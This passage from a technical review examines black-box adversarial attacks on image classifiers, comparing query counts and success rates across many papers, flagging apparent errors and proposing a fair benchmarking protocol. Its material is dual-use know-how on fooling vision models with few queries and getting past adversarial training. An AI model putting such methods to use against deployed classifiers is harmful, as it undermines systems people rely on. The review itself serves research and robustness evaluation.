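Meunier and colleagues also measured the effect of searching only the corners of the L∞ region by comparing two versions of an attack that uses diagonal CMA-ES. In the continuous version, each tile value can be anything between −ε and ε. In the corner version, the optimiser sets two numbers, a and b, for each tile value, which is then +ε with probability e^a / (e^a + e^b) and −ε otherwise.

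In untargeted attacks on Inception v3 with 30 tiles along each side, the corner version reduced the median number of queries from 189 to 20 and the mean from 533 to 424, with almost the same success rate. But in targeted attacks with 50 tiles along each side, it succeeded on only 64.2 per cent of images, compared with 94.0 per cent for the continuous version. Part of that drop may come from the random draw, because the same a and b can produce a different image and score each time.

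GenAttack's largest reduction in queries also came from changing what it searched. Using a lower-resolution perturbation and adaptive mutations cut the median query count on ImageNet to about a ninth, and from 163,995 to 21,966 on a defended version of the network. Alzantot and colleagues added both changes at once, so their results don't show how much each contributed.

The smaller perturbation probably did most of the work. It has 27,648 values instead of 268,203, about a tenth as many. The adaptive rule sets the mutation rate to

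ρ = max(0.1, 0.5 × 0.9^n),

where n is the number of times that 100 generations have passed without progress. With six candidates per generation, the median attack lasted about 1,850 generations, so n could reach 18 at most, and only if the attack made almost no progress. In most attacks the rate can't have fallen far. AutoZOOM's reliance on a smaller perturbation points the same way.

### Which score to lower

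SimBA lowers the probability of the true class. Other attacks use cross-entropy, which for an untargeted attack means lowering the logarithm of that probability. A search that only accepts or rejects changes accepts the same ones under either objective, because the logarithm falls whenever the probability does.

Minimizing the margin can lead to different decisions from minimizing the true class's probability, because the margin also depends on the strongest wrong class. Suppose the true class has probability 0.60 and the two wrong classes have 0.25 and 0.15. A change to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21 lowers the true class's probability but raises the margin from 0.35 to 0.37. A change to 0.61, 0.35 and 0.04 raises the probability but lowers the margin to 0.26. SimBA would keep the first change and reject the second, while an attack that uses the margin would do the opposite.

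In the Inception v3 tests by Meunier and colleagues, the objective mattered more than the population. If each failed attack is counted as using the full query budget, switching from cross-entropy to the margin-like objective cut queries by 40 per cent for the Cauchy (1+1) strategy and 22 per cent for full CMA-ES. Replacing the (1+1) strategy with full CMA-ES while keeping cross-entropy cut them by only 8 per cent.

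Opportunistic Target Selection (OTS), which Tariolle and Yger released in May 2026, makes an attack commit early to whichever wrong class is leading. They tested it on 100 images for each of five ImageNet networks, with an L∞ limit of 8/255. They ran each attack with OTS, without it, and with an "oracle" target (the class that the ordinary attack would eventually reach), for 4,500 runs in total. Square Attack used cross-entropy loss in these runs. The table gives success rates.

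| Network | SimBA | SimBA with OTS | Square Attack | Square Attack with OTS | Bandits | Bandits with OTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 78% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 37% | 35% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 85% | 100% | 100% | 49% | 41% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 70% | 81% | 94% | 25% | 24% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 52% | 100% | 100% | 28% | 24% |

Most of the benefit of OTS was on ResNet-50, which accounted for 27 of the 40 extra images that SimBA fooled and all of Square Attack's extra successes. Across all networks, SimBA succeeded on 75 per cent of images with OTS and 76 per cent with the oracle version, so a better choice of target would have added little.

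The target class has to be plausible. When it was a random wrong class, success on ResNet-50 fell to 14 per cent for SimBA and 53 per cent for Square Attack. Choosing the second-ranked class for the original image worked almost as well as OTS. In a longer test, SimBA succeeded 79 per cent of the time with the second-ranked class and 80 per cent with OTS.

OTS did not improve Square Attack's success rate when the attack used its usual margin loss. In a test on ResNet-50 with 15,000 iterations, the attack succeeded on 85.0 per cent of images with cross-entropy loss, 98.0 per cent with cross-entropy and OTS, and 98.7 per cent with the margin loss, with or without OTS. A rate of 98.7 per cent isn't possible with 100 images, so the margin runs must have used a different number, probably about 75. The difference between 98.0 and 98.7 per cent is therefore not meaningful, but the difference between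 85.0 and 98.7 per cent is too large to be explained by the choice of images.

Tariolle and Yger argue that OTS is still useful because the margin needs logits, which SimBA doesn't have access to. But the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, so any attacker who can run SimBA with OTS can calculate the margin from the same scores. Tariolle and Yger didn't test SimBA with a margin objective, which would be the natural comparison.

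They also take the lack of benefit for Bandits as a sign that gradient estimation already gives an attack a consistent direction. But Bandits succeeded on only 25 to 49 per cent of images in these runs, so its poor performance may be a better explanation. All the tests used 1,000 classes, and drifting between wrong classes may matter less on CIFAR-10, which has only nine wrong classes for each image.

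In targeted attacks, the margin can be the worse choice. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that it needed more queries than cross-entropy on ImageNet. They suggest that the strongest competing class keeps changing, so a change that pushes down one competitor may undo an earlier change that pushed down another. Cross-entropy for a target t,

−f_t(x′) + log Σ_k exp(f_k(x′)),

includes every class at once. Lowering it is the same as raising the target's probability.

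GenAttack's fitness function includes the other classes' scores as well as the target's. Alzantot and colleagues say this made the search more efficient than using the target's score alone. But the extra term can't change the order in which candidates rank, only the gaps between their fitness values, which affect how often each becomes a parent.

### Strokes instead of squares

Different distortion limits call for different patterns. Patch attacks restrict how many pixels change but let each changed pixel take any colour, so the change is usually visible. An area limit of 2 per cent therefore can't be compared with an L∞ limit of 0.05.

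*STROKE*, released in October 2026, draws thin rectangles at any angle. The attack tests 25 random strokes, adds the one that lowers the true class's probability most, and repeats. Once the strokes cover enough of the image, it removes strokes one at a time and tries 25 replacements for each, keeping any that improve the score. These are its results on ResNet-50 alongside new runs of two other patch attacks, with each failure counted as 10,000 queries.

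| Attack | Search | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | Greedy | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT | Evolutionary | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS | Random search | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

The greedy search was about 100 times faster than the evolutionary one but saved few queries. In successful attacks, IMPACT averaged about 437 queries and STROKE about 646, although STROKE also succeeded on some harder images.

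STROKE also had a looser area limit. It stops adding strokes when the average coverage of the whole batch reaches 2 per cent. That average includes images that already fool the classifier, whose coverage no longer grows, so the harder images can go well over the limit. In a test with a 1 per cent threshold, 64 per cent of images fooled the classifier by the time the attack stopped adding strokes. If those images averaged 0.6 per cent coverage, the rest had reached about 1.7 per cent.

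Replacing strokes raised the success rate in that test from 64.0 to 84.6 per cent. Some of the gain comes from extra queries, because the version without replacements stopped earlier. The attack took an average of 796 queries with random colours and 1,125 with white strokes. Testing 10 or 50 candidates per stroke instead of 25 had a smaller effect, raising the average to 913 or 948.

The comparison of shapes is harder to trust. On ResNet-50, the attack needed an average of 742 queries with circles 6.8 pixels wide and 1,485 with 6 × 6 squares. The two shapes have almost the same area and look nearly identical at that scale, so the gap is more likely due to a difference in software or settings than to geometry.

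### Vision transformers

ViT-B/16 divides a photograph 224 pixels wide into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide, and applies its first set of weights once to each patch instead of sliding a filter across the image. With the usual ImageNet schedule, Square Attack's squares are 13 pixels wide after 1,000 queries, too small to cover a whole patch. The convolution argument therefore gives little reason to expect squares to work well against ViT-B/16.

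Square Attack still works on ViT-B/16. In tests by Tariolle and Yger, it fooled this network on all 100 images even with cross-entropy, but failed on 19 for ResNet-50. The similarity of neighbouring pixels may explain this better than filters do.

Square Attack's striped starting image may help less against transformers. In tests by Krone and colleagues, the attack's mean query count was similar on Inception v3 and the transformer ViT-B/16, but its median was about three times as high on ViT-B/16. A less effective starting image would have this effect, because a good start mainly lowers the median.

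Strokes also work on transformers. With a nominal limit of 2 per cent, *STROKE* reports averages of 592 queries on DeiT-B, 780 on Swin-B and 1,131 on ViT-B/16, compared with 653 and 796 on the convolutional networks ConvNeXt-B and ResNet-50. For Patch-RS on ViT-B/16, the paper gives an average of 1,524 queries copied from earlier work and 2,915 from its own run, so copied figures are unreliable here. None of these studies compared squares with scattered pixels on a transformer, so it is unclear how much of the reduction in queries on ResNet-50 depends on convolution.

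## Head-to-head results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and whether they were fair

Two studies compare an evolutionary attack directly with a single-image search on small images. Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack against Square Attack and AdversarialPSO in 2022, and Ilie and colleagues tested EvoBA against SimBA in 2021. Both papers report that the evolutionary attack did better, but both comparisons have flaws large enough to change that result.

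### QuEry Attack, Square Attack and AdversarialPSO

Lapid and colleagues attacked 200 correctly classified images from each of CIFAR-10 and MNIST, under an L∞ limit and with a budget of 42,000 queries. The table gives the success rate and median query count at the loosest and tightest L∞ limits they tried.

| Network | ε | QuEry Attack | Square Attack | AdversarialPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Inception v3 | 24/255 | 100%, 1 | 89.5%, 5 | 97.5%, 31 |
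| CIFAR-10, Inception v3 | 6/255 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 | 94.5%, 223 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 24/255 | 100%, 2 | 92.0%, 8 | 97.5%, 31 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 6/255 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 | 94.5%, 223 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 24/255 | 100%, 1 | 89.5%, 5 | 97.5%, 31 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 6/255 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 | 94.5%, 223 |
| MNIST, small network | 80/255 | 100%, 5 | 86.0%, 14 | 76%, 2,675 |
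| MNIST, small network | 60/255 | 93.5%, 72 | 93.0%, 77 | 99%, 292 |

QuEry Attack leads in every comparison at the loosest limits, but those tests are so easy that its random starting stripes usually succeed before any evolution happens. The results at the tightest limits are mixed. On Inception v3 at 6/255, QuEry Attack had the lowest success rate of the three attacks. At that limit, it needed roughly two to three times as many queries as AdversarialPSO on every network. On MNIST at 60/255, it succeeded on 93.5 per cent of images, compared with 99 per cent for AdversarialPSO. The abstract still calls QuEry Attack superior in both success and query efficiency.

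### Square Attack's inflated query counts

In all 26 tests, including those on ImageNet, Square Attack's median is two more than a multiple of 3 (5, 8, 14, 17, 23 and so on up to 890). The medians take 15 different values, and if their remainders on division by 3 were random, the chance that all 15 would match is about one in five million. QuEry Attack's medians don't follow this pattern.

Lapid and colleagues ran Square Attack from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public library of attacks. The pattern almost certainly means the library's version calls the classifier three times per step. The attack itself needs only one call per step, to score the new proposal, because an attacker can store the current image's score.

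If so, a reported count of n corresponds to (n − 2)/3 necessary queries. A count of 5 becomes 1, which is a success with the first striped image. These are the converted medians at the tightest limits:

| Test | QuEry Attack | Square Attack, reported | Square Attack, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, 6/255 | 428 | 776 | 258 |
| ResNet-50, 6/255 | 565 | 449 | 149 |
| VGG-16, 6/255 | 741 | 890 | 296 |
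| MNIST, 60/255 | 72 | 77 | 25 |

In the published table, QuEry Attack has the lower median in 24 of the 26 tests. After conversion, QuEry Attack has the lower median in three tests and Square Attack in 13, and the other ten are ties.

The ImageNet tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who used their own code and almost the same limit as the 12/255 tests, provide a check on the converted figures. They measured a median of 1 on VGG-16, where the converted median is 1 and the reported one is 5. On ResNet-50 they measured 11, compared with 8 converted and 26 reported, and on Inception v3 they measured 24, compared with 10 converted and 32 reported. The converted medians are much closer to their measurements on the first two networks, but the reported median is closer on Inception v3.

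These medians may favor Square Attack if they exclude failed attacks, since it failed more often than QuEry Attack in most of the CIFAR-10 tests. But on ResNet-50 at 6/255, Square Attack's converted median would have to rise almost fourfold to reach QuEry Attack's.

### Success rates that fall as the limit rises

Square Attack's success rates are also suspect, because they fall as the perturbation limit loosens. On CIFAR-10 with Inception v3, it succeeded on 95.5 per cent of images at 6/255, 94.5 at 12/255, 92.5 at 18/255 and 89.5 at 24/255. A looser limit should make the task easier, since every change allowed at 6/255 is also allowed at 24/255. If the 200 images were the same each time, the attack fooled at least 12 of them at the tightest limit but not at the loosest.

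Square Attack always changes pixels by the full amount allowed, so at 24/255 it can't try the smaller changes that worked at 6/255. In principle, the larger changes could fail on an image where the smaller ones worked. But full-size changes that worked at 24/255 existed for all 200 images, because QuEry Attack, which uses the same stripes and squares at full size, succeeded on every one.

The same fault appears on MNIST, where Square Attack's success rate fell from 93.0 to 86.0 per cent as the limit rose from 60/255 to 80/255. It also appears on ImageNet with Inception v3, where the rate fell from 99.0 to 95.5 per cent as the limit rose from 6/255 to 12/255.

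Lapid and colleagues don't state which settings they used for Square Attack. A poor starting square size could slow the attack, and a budget of 42,000 queries would stretch the usual schedule so that large squares last about four times as long. Neither explains why the attack would fail more often when the task is easier. A shortage of queries doesn't explain it either, because even if the budget counted all three calls per step, the attack could take about 14,000 steps, and at 24/255 it fooled most images in one or two steps.

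An error in the software, or in how the authors recorded successes, is more likely. The journal version has the same figures as the preprint, so this isn't a misprint that the authors later corrected. Other tests also suggest that Square Attack should have done better. Krone and colleagues found in 2026 that it succeeded on more than 99.8 per cent of CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. In Lapid and colleagues' tests, it failed on 5.5 to 13 per cent at 12/255, a looser limit.

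The published success rates are therefore poor evidence that QuEry Attack is more reliable than Square Attack, and the query counts probably favour Square Attack. Lapid and colleagues say they lost weeks to buggy software and broken links while looking for attacks to compare with, so such problems may be common.

### AdversarialPSO's copied results

The AdversarialPSO columns report fewer separate results than they appear to. Because of technical difficulties, Lapid and colleagues ran this attack only on the networks its own code supported, which for CIFAR-10 and MNIST were ones the AdversarialPSO team had trained. Lapid and colleagues then copied the results into the rows for every other network, so the CIFAR-10 figures are identical for Inception v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

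The 12 CIFAR-10 entries for AdversarialPSO come from four measurements, none on a network used to test QuEry Attack. At 6/255, QuEry Attack's success rate ranged from 91.0 to 99.0 per cent depending on the network, and AdversarialPSO's single figure of 94.5 per cent lies within that range, so we can't tell from this comparison which attack is better.

AdversarialPSO's MNIST results also get worse at the larger perturbation limit, where they should improve. Its success rate falls from 99 per cent at 60/255 to 76 per cent at 80/255, while its query count rises from 292 to 2,675. Swapping the two rows would put both figures in the expected order. If the rows were mixed up, AdversarialPSO's success rate at 60/255 would be 76 per cent, well below QuEry Attack's 93.5 per cent instead of above it. The same swap wouldn't fix Square Attack's MNIST results, because its query counts are already in the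 expected order.

### EvoBA and SimBA on CIFAR-10

Ilie and colleagues ran EvoBA, SimBA and a baseline of unguided random changes themselves, and added published figures for SimBA and AutoZOOM. L0 is the number of colour values changed, and dashes mark figures that the original papers don't give.

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | EvoBA | 100% | 178.56 | 17.67 | 1.82 |
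| CIFAR-10 | SimBA, new run | 100% | 206.5 | 99.46 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | SimBA, published | 100% | 322 | – | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | AutoZOOM, published | 100% | 85.6 | – | 1.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random baseline | 69.5% | 161.2 | 97.17 | 3.89 |
| MNIST | EvoBA | 100% | 301.4 | 29.32 | 3.69 |
| MNIST | SimBA, new run | 56% | 196.86 | 48.16 | 2.37 |
| MNIST | AutoZOOM, published | 100% | 98.82 | – | 3.3 |
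| MNIST | Random baseline | 60.5% | 576.1 | 93.98 | 5.59 |

The new CIFAR-10 runs used the same ResNet-50, and EvoBA needed 14 per cent fewer queries than SimBA. But Ilie and colleagues tested EvoBA on 2,000 images and SimBA on 50. If the standard deviation of SimBA's query count across images is about equal to its mean, the average over 50 images has a standard error of about 29 queries, which is as large as the 28-query gap between the attacks. EvoBA's success rate was higher at every budget up to 2,000 queries, but that comparison relies on the same 50 SimBA images.

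SimBA's published figure of 322 queries makes EvoBA's lead look much larger. It is 116 queries higher than SimBA's figure in the new runs, and that difference is four times the gap between the two attacks in those runs. The main reason is probably that the two SimBA figures measure different tasks, since Guo and colleagues measured 322 in targeted attacks, while EvoBA's attacks were untargeted. Guo and colleagues also used targeted attacks to get their figure of 353 for SimBA with wave patterns, which Ilie and colleagues also list, so neither published figure belongs in an untargeted comparison.

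The attacks also produce different kinds of distortion. EvoBA gives about six pixels new random colours, while SimBA changes about 100 colour values by 0.2 each, but the L2 distances are nearly the same. An L0 limit of 20 values would rule out most of SimBA's images, and an L∞ limit of 0.2 would rule out most of EvoBA's. The new runs suggest that the attacks need a similar number of queries when neither limit applies. EvoBA needed slightly fewer, but the difference may be due to chance.

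### Why SimBA failed on MNIST

On MNIST, EvoBA succeeded on all 200 images and SimBA on only 112 against the same small network, a gap too large to be chance. Ilie and colleagues suggest that a simple network on an easy task may be harder to attack. That might explain why the attacks need more queries on MNIST, but not the difference in their success rates.

SimBA's step size is one likely cause. Ilie and colleagues used 0.2, the value Guo and colleagues chose for colour photographs. SimBA changes each pixel only once, so with this step size it can turn a black pixel dark grey but no lighter, whereas EvoBA can turn it white. EvoBA's successful MNIST images were an average L2 distance of 3.69 from the originals. To move that far in steps of 0.2, SimBA would need to change (3.69/0.2)² ≈ 340 pixels, or 43 per cent of the image. Most of an MNIST image is black background, which SimBA can only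 brighten, so on many images it may run out of useful pixels before it gets that far. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tuned SimBA for an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, they chose a step size of 0.50.

However, SimBA's reported average L2 distance of 2.37 doesn't fit a step size of 0.2. SimBA changed an average of 48.16 pixels, so if no pixel changed by more than 0.2, the average distance couldn't exceed 0.2 × √48.16 ≈ 1.39. A distance of 2.37 would require a typical change of at least 2.37/√48.16 ≈ 0.34 per pixel.

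The other rows don't show this problem. SimBA's CIFAR-10 distance of 1.73 is below its maximum of 0.2 × √99.46 ≈ 1.99. The random baseline's MNIST distance is 0.577 per changed pixel, which matches the 1/√3 expected from random brightness values on a black background. The distance measurements therefore seem sound, and SimBA probably used a larger step size on MNIST than the paper states or changed some pixels more than once. Either would weaken the argument that small steps caused the failures.

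Rounding is another possible cause. Networks are often extremely confident on MNIST, and standard software rounds a probability to exactly 1 when it is within about one part in 30 million of 1. If the reported probability stays at 1 after every change SimBA tries, SimBA rejects them all. EvoBA moves to its best child even when the probability hasn't fallen, so it keeps changing the image until the probability starts to fall.

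This would explain why SimBA's successful attacks were so quick, changing on average only 48 of the 784 available pixels. If the main problem were a gradual shortage of useful pixels, more of the successes should have come late. Rerunning SimBA on logits with several step sizes would distinguish between the two explanations.

### Comparing EvoBA's easiest images with SimBA's successes

Ilie and colleagues recognised that SimBA's average query count leaves out the images on which SimBA failed. To compensate, they averaged EvoBA's queries over only the 56 per cent of images on which it needed the fewest. That average was 192.79, slightly below SimBA's 196.86, and they concluded that EvoBA is more efficient.

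This comparison favours EvoBA by design, because its 112 fastest attacks have the lowest average query count of any 112 of its results. A fair comparison would use the 112 images that SimBA fooled, and EvoBA's average on those must be at least 192.79 queries.

EvoBA's lead of four queries could easily disappear. Its overall average was 301.4, so it needed an average of about 440 queries on the other 88 images. If two of SimBA's 112 images came from that harder group and replaced two typical easy ones, EvoBA's average would rise by 2 × (440 − 193)/112 ≈ 4.4 queries, and SimBA would be ahead. EvoBA also changed the images more. Even when Ilie and colleagues picked the 56 per cent with the smallest L2 distances, EvoBA's average distance was 3.07, compared with 2.37 for SimBA.

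### AutoZOOM and the random baseline

Ilie and colleagues report that AutoZOOM needed about half as many queries as EvoBA on CIFAR-10 and a third as many on MNIST, with similar L2 distances, yet they describe EvoBA as more query-efficient. EvoBA averaged fewer queries only on ImageNet, where it needed 1,242 against ResNet-50 and AutoZOOM needed 1,695 against Inception v3.

None of these comparisons used the same network for both attacks. Ilie and colleagues note that the MNIST network AutoZOOM attacked was probably harder to attack because of how it was trained, so the mismatch may understate AutoZOOM's lead. They list Inception v3 as AutoZOOM's target on CIFAR-10, but its CIFAR-10 tests used a smaller network. AutoZOOM also needs the probabilities of all the classes, while EvoBA doesn't. AutoZOOM may well be faster for an attacker who has all the probabilities, but confirming that would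 require testing both attacks on the same network.

The random baseline fooled 121 of the 200 MNIST images, nine more than SimBA, without learning anything from the scores. A guided search that does no better than unguided changes has probably been set up badly, though the baseline had an advantage over SimBA because it changed about twice as many pixels and reached more than twice the L2 distance. On CIFAR-10, its lead over EvoBA at budgets below 112 queries also came with much larger changes. The baseline both failed more often and distorted the images more, and Guo and colleagues warn that either can make an attack appear to need fewer queries.

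### A hybrid attack with missing queries

In *GenGradAttack* (2024), Agarwal and Pope added gradient estimation to GenAttack and tested the hybrid on MNIST. They report that, with an L∞ limit of 0.3 and a chosen target class, it succeeded on 95.06 per cent of images with a median of 556 queries. For GenAttack, their table gives 94.25 per cent and 996 queries, but their abstract gives a success rate of 100 per cent. Alzantot and colleagues had published the same median of 996 alongside a 100 per cent success rate, so Agarwal and Pope probably copied at least that number.

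The hybrid's own query count is harder to believe. Its algorithm estimates a gradient for every child using ZOO's method, which takes 1,568 queries for a full estimate on an MNIST image. That is nearly three times the median for a whole attack, and one of the paper's examples succeeded after 26 queries.

The gap is wider on ImageNet, where a full gradient estimate for a photograph 299 pixels wide takes 536,406 queries but the hybrid's reported median is 7,254. The running times suggest that the program didn't make all these queries and leave them uncounted. One attack with 5,986 reported queries took about 3.6 seconds per query, far too little time for a large network to perform hundreds of thousands of evaluations. The program may have measured only a few values, or obtained its gradients in some way that the query count leaves out. In either case, the figure of 556 isn't good evidence that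 adding gradients to a genetic algorithm halves its queries.

### A code error in Bandits

Errors in research software can also make a rival attack look weaker across several papers. Andriushchenko and colleagues found one in the code for Bandits, the gradient-estimating attack that reuses earlier estimates. ImageNet networks usually expect standardised images, made by subtracting each colour channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The Bandits code skipped this step when selecting correctly classified images to attack.

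The attack therefore ran only on images that the network recognised even in the wrong format. Those images were probably easier than average to classify and harder to fool, so Bandits looked worse than it was. On VGG-16 with an L∞ limit of 0.05, fixing the code reduced its failure rate from 8.4 to 2.0 per cent. The L2 results improved on all three networks:

| Network | Failures, published | Failures, corrected | Mean queries, published | Mean queries, corrected |
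|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 15.5% | 9.8% | 1,858 | 1,486 |
| ResNet-50 | 9.7% | 6.8% | 993 | 939 |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 10.2% | 594 | 511 |

Square Attack still beat the corrected version, but by less than the original figures suggested. Copying the old figures into a new paper repeats the error, even if no faulty code is run.

The error may also have affected later tests. In 2022, Wang ran Bandits at the same L∞ limit and budget, and it failed on 8.4 per cent of images for Inception v3, 3.4 per cent for ResNet-50 and 4.6 per cent for VGG-16. Those rates are more than twice the corrected ones, while Wang's results for Square Attack are close to the original ones. Wang doesn't mention the error, so the old code could plausibly explain the higher rates, but so could different settings.

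### Different networks, feedback and resources

Surveys can create unfair comparisons even when every figure is correct. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) puts untargeted CIFAR-10 results from five papers in one table. One label-only attack needed an average of 384,204 queries on ResNet-50, while the Parsimonious attack by Moon and colleagues needed 1,261 on ResNet-32. The survey remarks that Parsimonious succeeded on only 48 per cent of images, but that network had been trained to resist attacks. The label-only attack had no access to the network's scores. The table includes neither fact, so a reader can't tell how much of each difference comes from the attack.

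An attacker's other resources also matter. In their survey, Suya and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker can query the target, how much the target reveals, how much useful data the attacker starts with, and whether the attacker has access to pretrained networks. They found papers that gave a new attack more of these resources than the attacks it was compared with, then credited the improvement to the method.

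Suya and colleagues tested this with ODS-RGF, a gradient-estimating attack that uses substitute networks. They report that it needed an average of 1,242 queries, compared with 2,317 for ordinary Square Attack. When they also gave Square Attack substitute networks, its average fell to 117, less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's. It still succeeded on every image, while ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7 per cent.

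The choice of task can also favour one family of methods. Suya and colleagues note that attacks that estimate gradients tend to do better at finding the smallest change, while attacks without gradient estimates tend to do better within a fixed limit on the change, especially in L∞. Most of the comparisons above use a fixed L∞ limit, which suits random search and evolution.

### Benchmarks and recent tests

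BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, removes many of these differences by running the attacks in shared software. It covers 29 query-based attacks and 30 that rely on substitute networks, and its results come from 14,950 evaluations on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each evaluation runs one attack on a set of images, against one network with one group of settings. The software divides each query-based attack into a starting image, a query, a method for generating changes and a rule for accepting them. Researchers can therefore change one part and keep the others fixed, as they need to do when testing the effect of population size or square shape.

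The benchmark doesn't show whether evolution or random search is better. Its top score-based attack, MCG, uses substitute networks, as do the other methods that Zheng and colleagues highlight for needing few queries and small changes. An attacker without such networks should compare only the attacks that don't need them. The benchmark also has no MNIST results, and its attacks date from 2017 to 2023.

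Zheng and colleagues found that images far from the boundary between two classes need more queries with every type of query-based attack they studied. Two papers that test the same attack on different images can therefore report different average query counts, even on the same network.

The 2026 test by Krone and colleagues comes close to a fair comparison on CIFAR-10, because it used the same network, images and limit for RIBA, Square Attack and SimBA. However, it didn't include a genetic algorithm or an evolution strategy, and Zarzecki and Arabas's 2026 test of population methods didn't include Square Attack.

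Undefended CIFAR-10 networks may also be so easy to attack that success rates can't distinguish between good attacks. Wang planned to compare Bandits, NES, Square Attack and a fourth method on CIFAR-10 but switched to ImageNet because all four succeeded on nearly every image. Suya and colleagues describe untargeted attacks on standard networks as mostly solved and recommend testing targeted attacks and networks trained to resist attacks.

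### A protocol for a fair test

A researcher who wants to compare an evolutionary attack with random search on CIFAR-10 or MNIST could follow these steps:

1. **Set one task.** Give every attack the same goal, distance measure and limit. On CIFAR-10, include targeted attacks and limits below 8/255, where success rates are more likely to differ.
2. **Use the same networks and images.** Build any standardisation into the network, and check its accuracy before selecting images. Attack at least 1,000 correctly classified images, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points when the success rate is 95 per cent.
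3. **Give every attacker the same information.** Provide logits to all the attacks or to none, and treat substitute networks the same way. Run each attack with its own objective and with a shared one.
4. **Tune every attack equally.** Allow the same number of tuning queries for each, on separate images. Include SimBA's step size, Square Attack's starting square and the size of the population.
5. **Reproduce a published result first.** Run each competing attack on a network from its original paper. If the result is much worse than the published one, find out why before using the attack in a comparison.
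6. **Count queries outside the attack's code.** Send every image through one shared counter, store the scores of images already tested, and stop at the first success. Include any queries used to estimate gradients.
7. **Check the final images separately.** Confirm that each image has a wrong label, valid pixel values and a distance within the limit.
8. **Look for impossible results.** Success shouldn't fall noticeably when the limit is looser, and SimBA's L2 distance shouldn't exceed its step size times the square root of the number of accepted steps. Include a random baseline that makes the same kind of changes under the same limit.
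9. **Publish the result for every image.** Give the query count, or mark the attack as failed, so that others can compare attacks on the same images and at any budget.

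## Defended classifiers and classifiers that return only labels

Nearly all the comparisons so far used undefended networks that return a score for every class. Real targets may be harder to attack, because a developer can train a network to resist attacks, change each image before classifying it, distort the scores or return only the label. An attack that performs best on undefended networks may do worse than others in any of these cases.

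### Networks trained to resist attacks

Adversarial training is the standard defence. The developer attacks the network during training and adds the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Researchers usually measure the trained network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack, so a stronger attack gives a lower figure.

Other defences only mask the gradient, so the network looks robust until someone tries an attack that doesn't need gradients.

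Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on two adversarially trained MNIST networks with an L∞ limit of 0.3. It reduced the robust accuracy of Madry and colleagues' network to 88.25 per cent, compared with 88.13 per cent for the best white-box attack. It beat the best white-box result on the other network, trained with a method called TRADES, by reducing robust accuracy to 92.58 per cent instead of 93.33. The differences were 12 and 75 images out of the 10,000 in MNIST's test set.

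The tests allowed up to 50 runs of 20,000 queries each, or a million queries per image, and counted the attack as a success if any run worked. At the same limit, GenAttack's median on an undefended MNIST network was 996 queries. A developer can run a million queries per image on their own network, but an attacker who pays for each query probably can't afford to.

Madry and colleagues trained their network against L∞ attacks, and the network masks its gradients under an L2 limit. The table gives its robust accuracy at three L2 limits. PGD is a standard white-box attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient. Each black-box attack was limited to 10,000 queries per image.

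| Attack | L2 limit 2.0 | L2 limit 2.5 | L2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 runs | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

SignHunter came close to Square Attack's success rate on ImageNet under an L∞ limit, but it hardly worked here. It changes every pixel by the same amount, which under an L2 limit of 2 is only 2/√784 ≈ 0.07, far below the changes of 0.3 that the network was trained to resist. SimBA's problem was that, at the step size of 0.5 chosen for this network, it reaches the same L2 limit after about (2/0.5)² = 16 accepted steps and can't undo any of them.

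The ranking of attacks can also change between datasets when the defence stays the same. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked networks protected by two methods that mask gradients, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing. On MNIST, Bandits was the stronger attack, leaving a robust accuracy of 33 to 37 per cent, compared with 62 to 66 per cent for SignHunter. On CIFAR-10, SignHunter did better than Bandits against both defences. Square Attack left no more than 7.2 per cent on any of the four networks, using a single run of up to 20,000 queries.

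### Attacks that use substitute networks

Adversarial training can weaken attacks that rely on substitute networks even more. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) attacked ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with an L∞ limit of 4/255. TREMBA and BASES combine queries with substitute networks.

| Attack | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 |
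|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 90% | 4% |
| BASES | 81% | 3% |
| Square Attack | 79% | 16% |

Of the three attacks, Square Attack had the lowest success rate on the ordinary network and the highest on the defended one. Its rate of 79 per cent on the ordinary network is uncertain, because Djilani and colleagues also give that figure for a test at 16/255, but their detailed results do show the fall to 16 per cent on the defended network.

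The substitutes in these tests were undefended. When Djilani and colleagues ran BASES with adversarially trained substitutes, its success rate against Swin-L, a strongly defended transformer, rose from 1.3 to 12.6 per cent, above Square Attack's 8.7 per cent. Which attack works better therefore depends on the substitutes the attacker already has.

### Evolutionary attacks on defended networks

Lapid and colleagues tested QuEry Attack on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 200 images and up to 84,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded on 94.5 per cent of images at 18/255, with a median of 156 queries, and on 85.0 per cent at 12/255, with a median of 487. On undefended networks at 12/255, the medians were between 20 and 96 queries.

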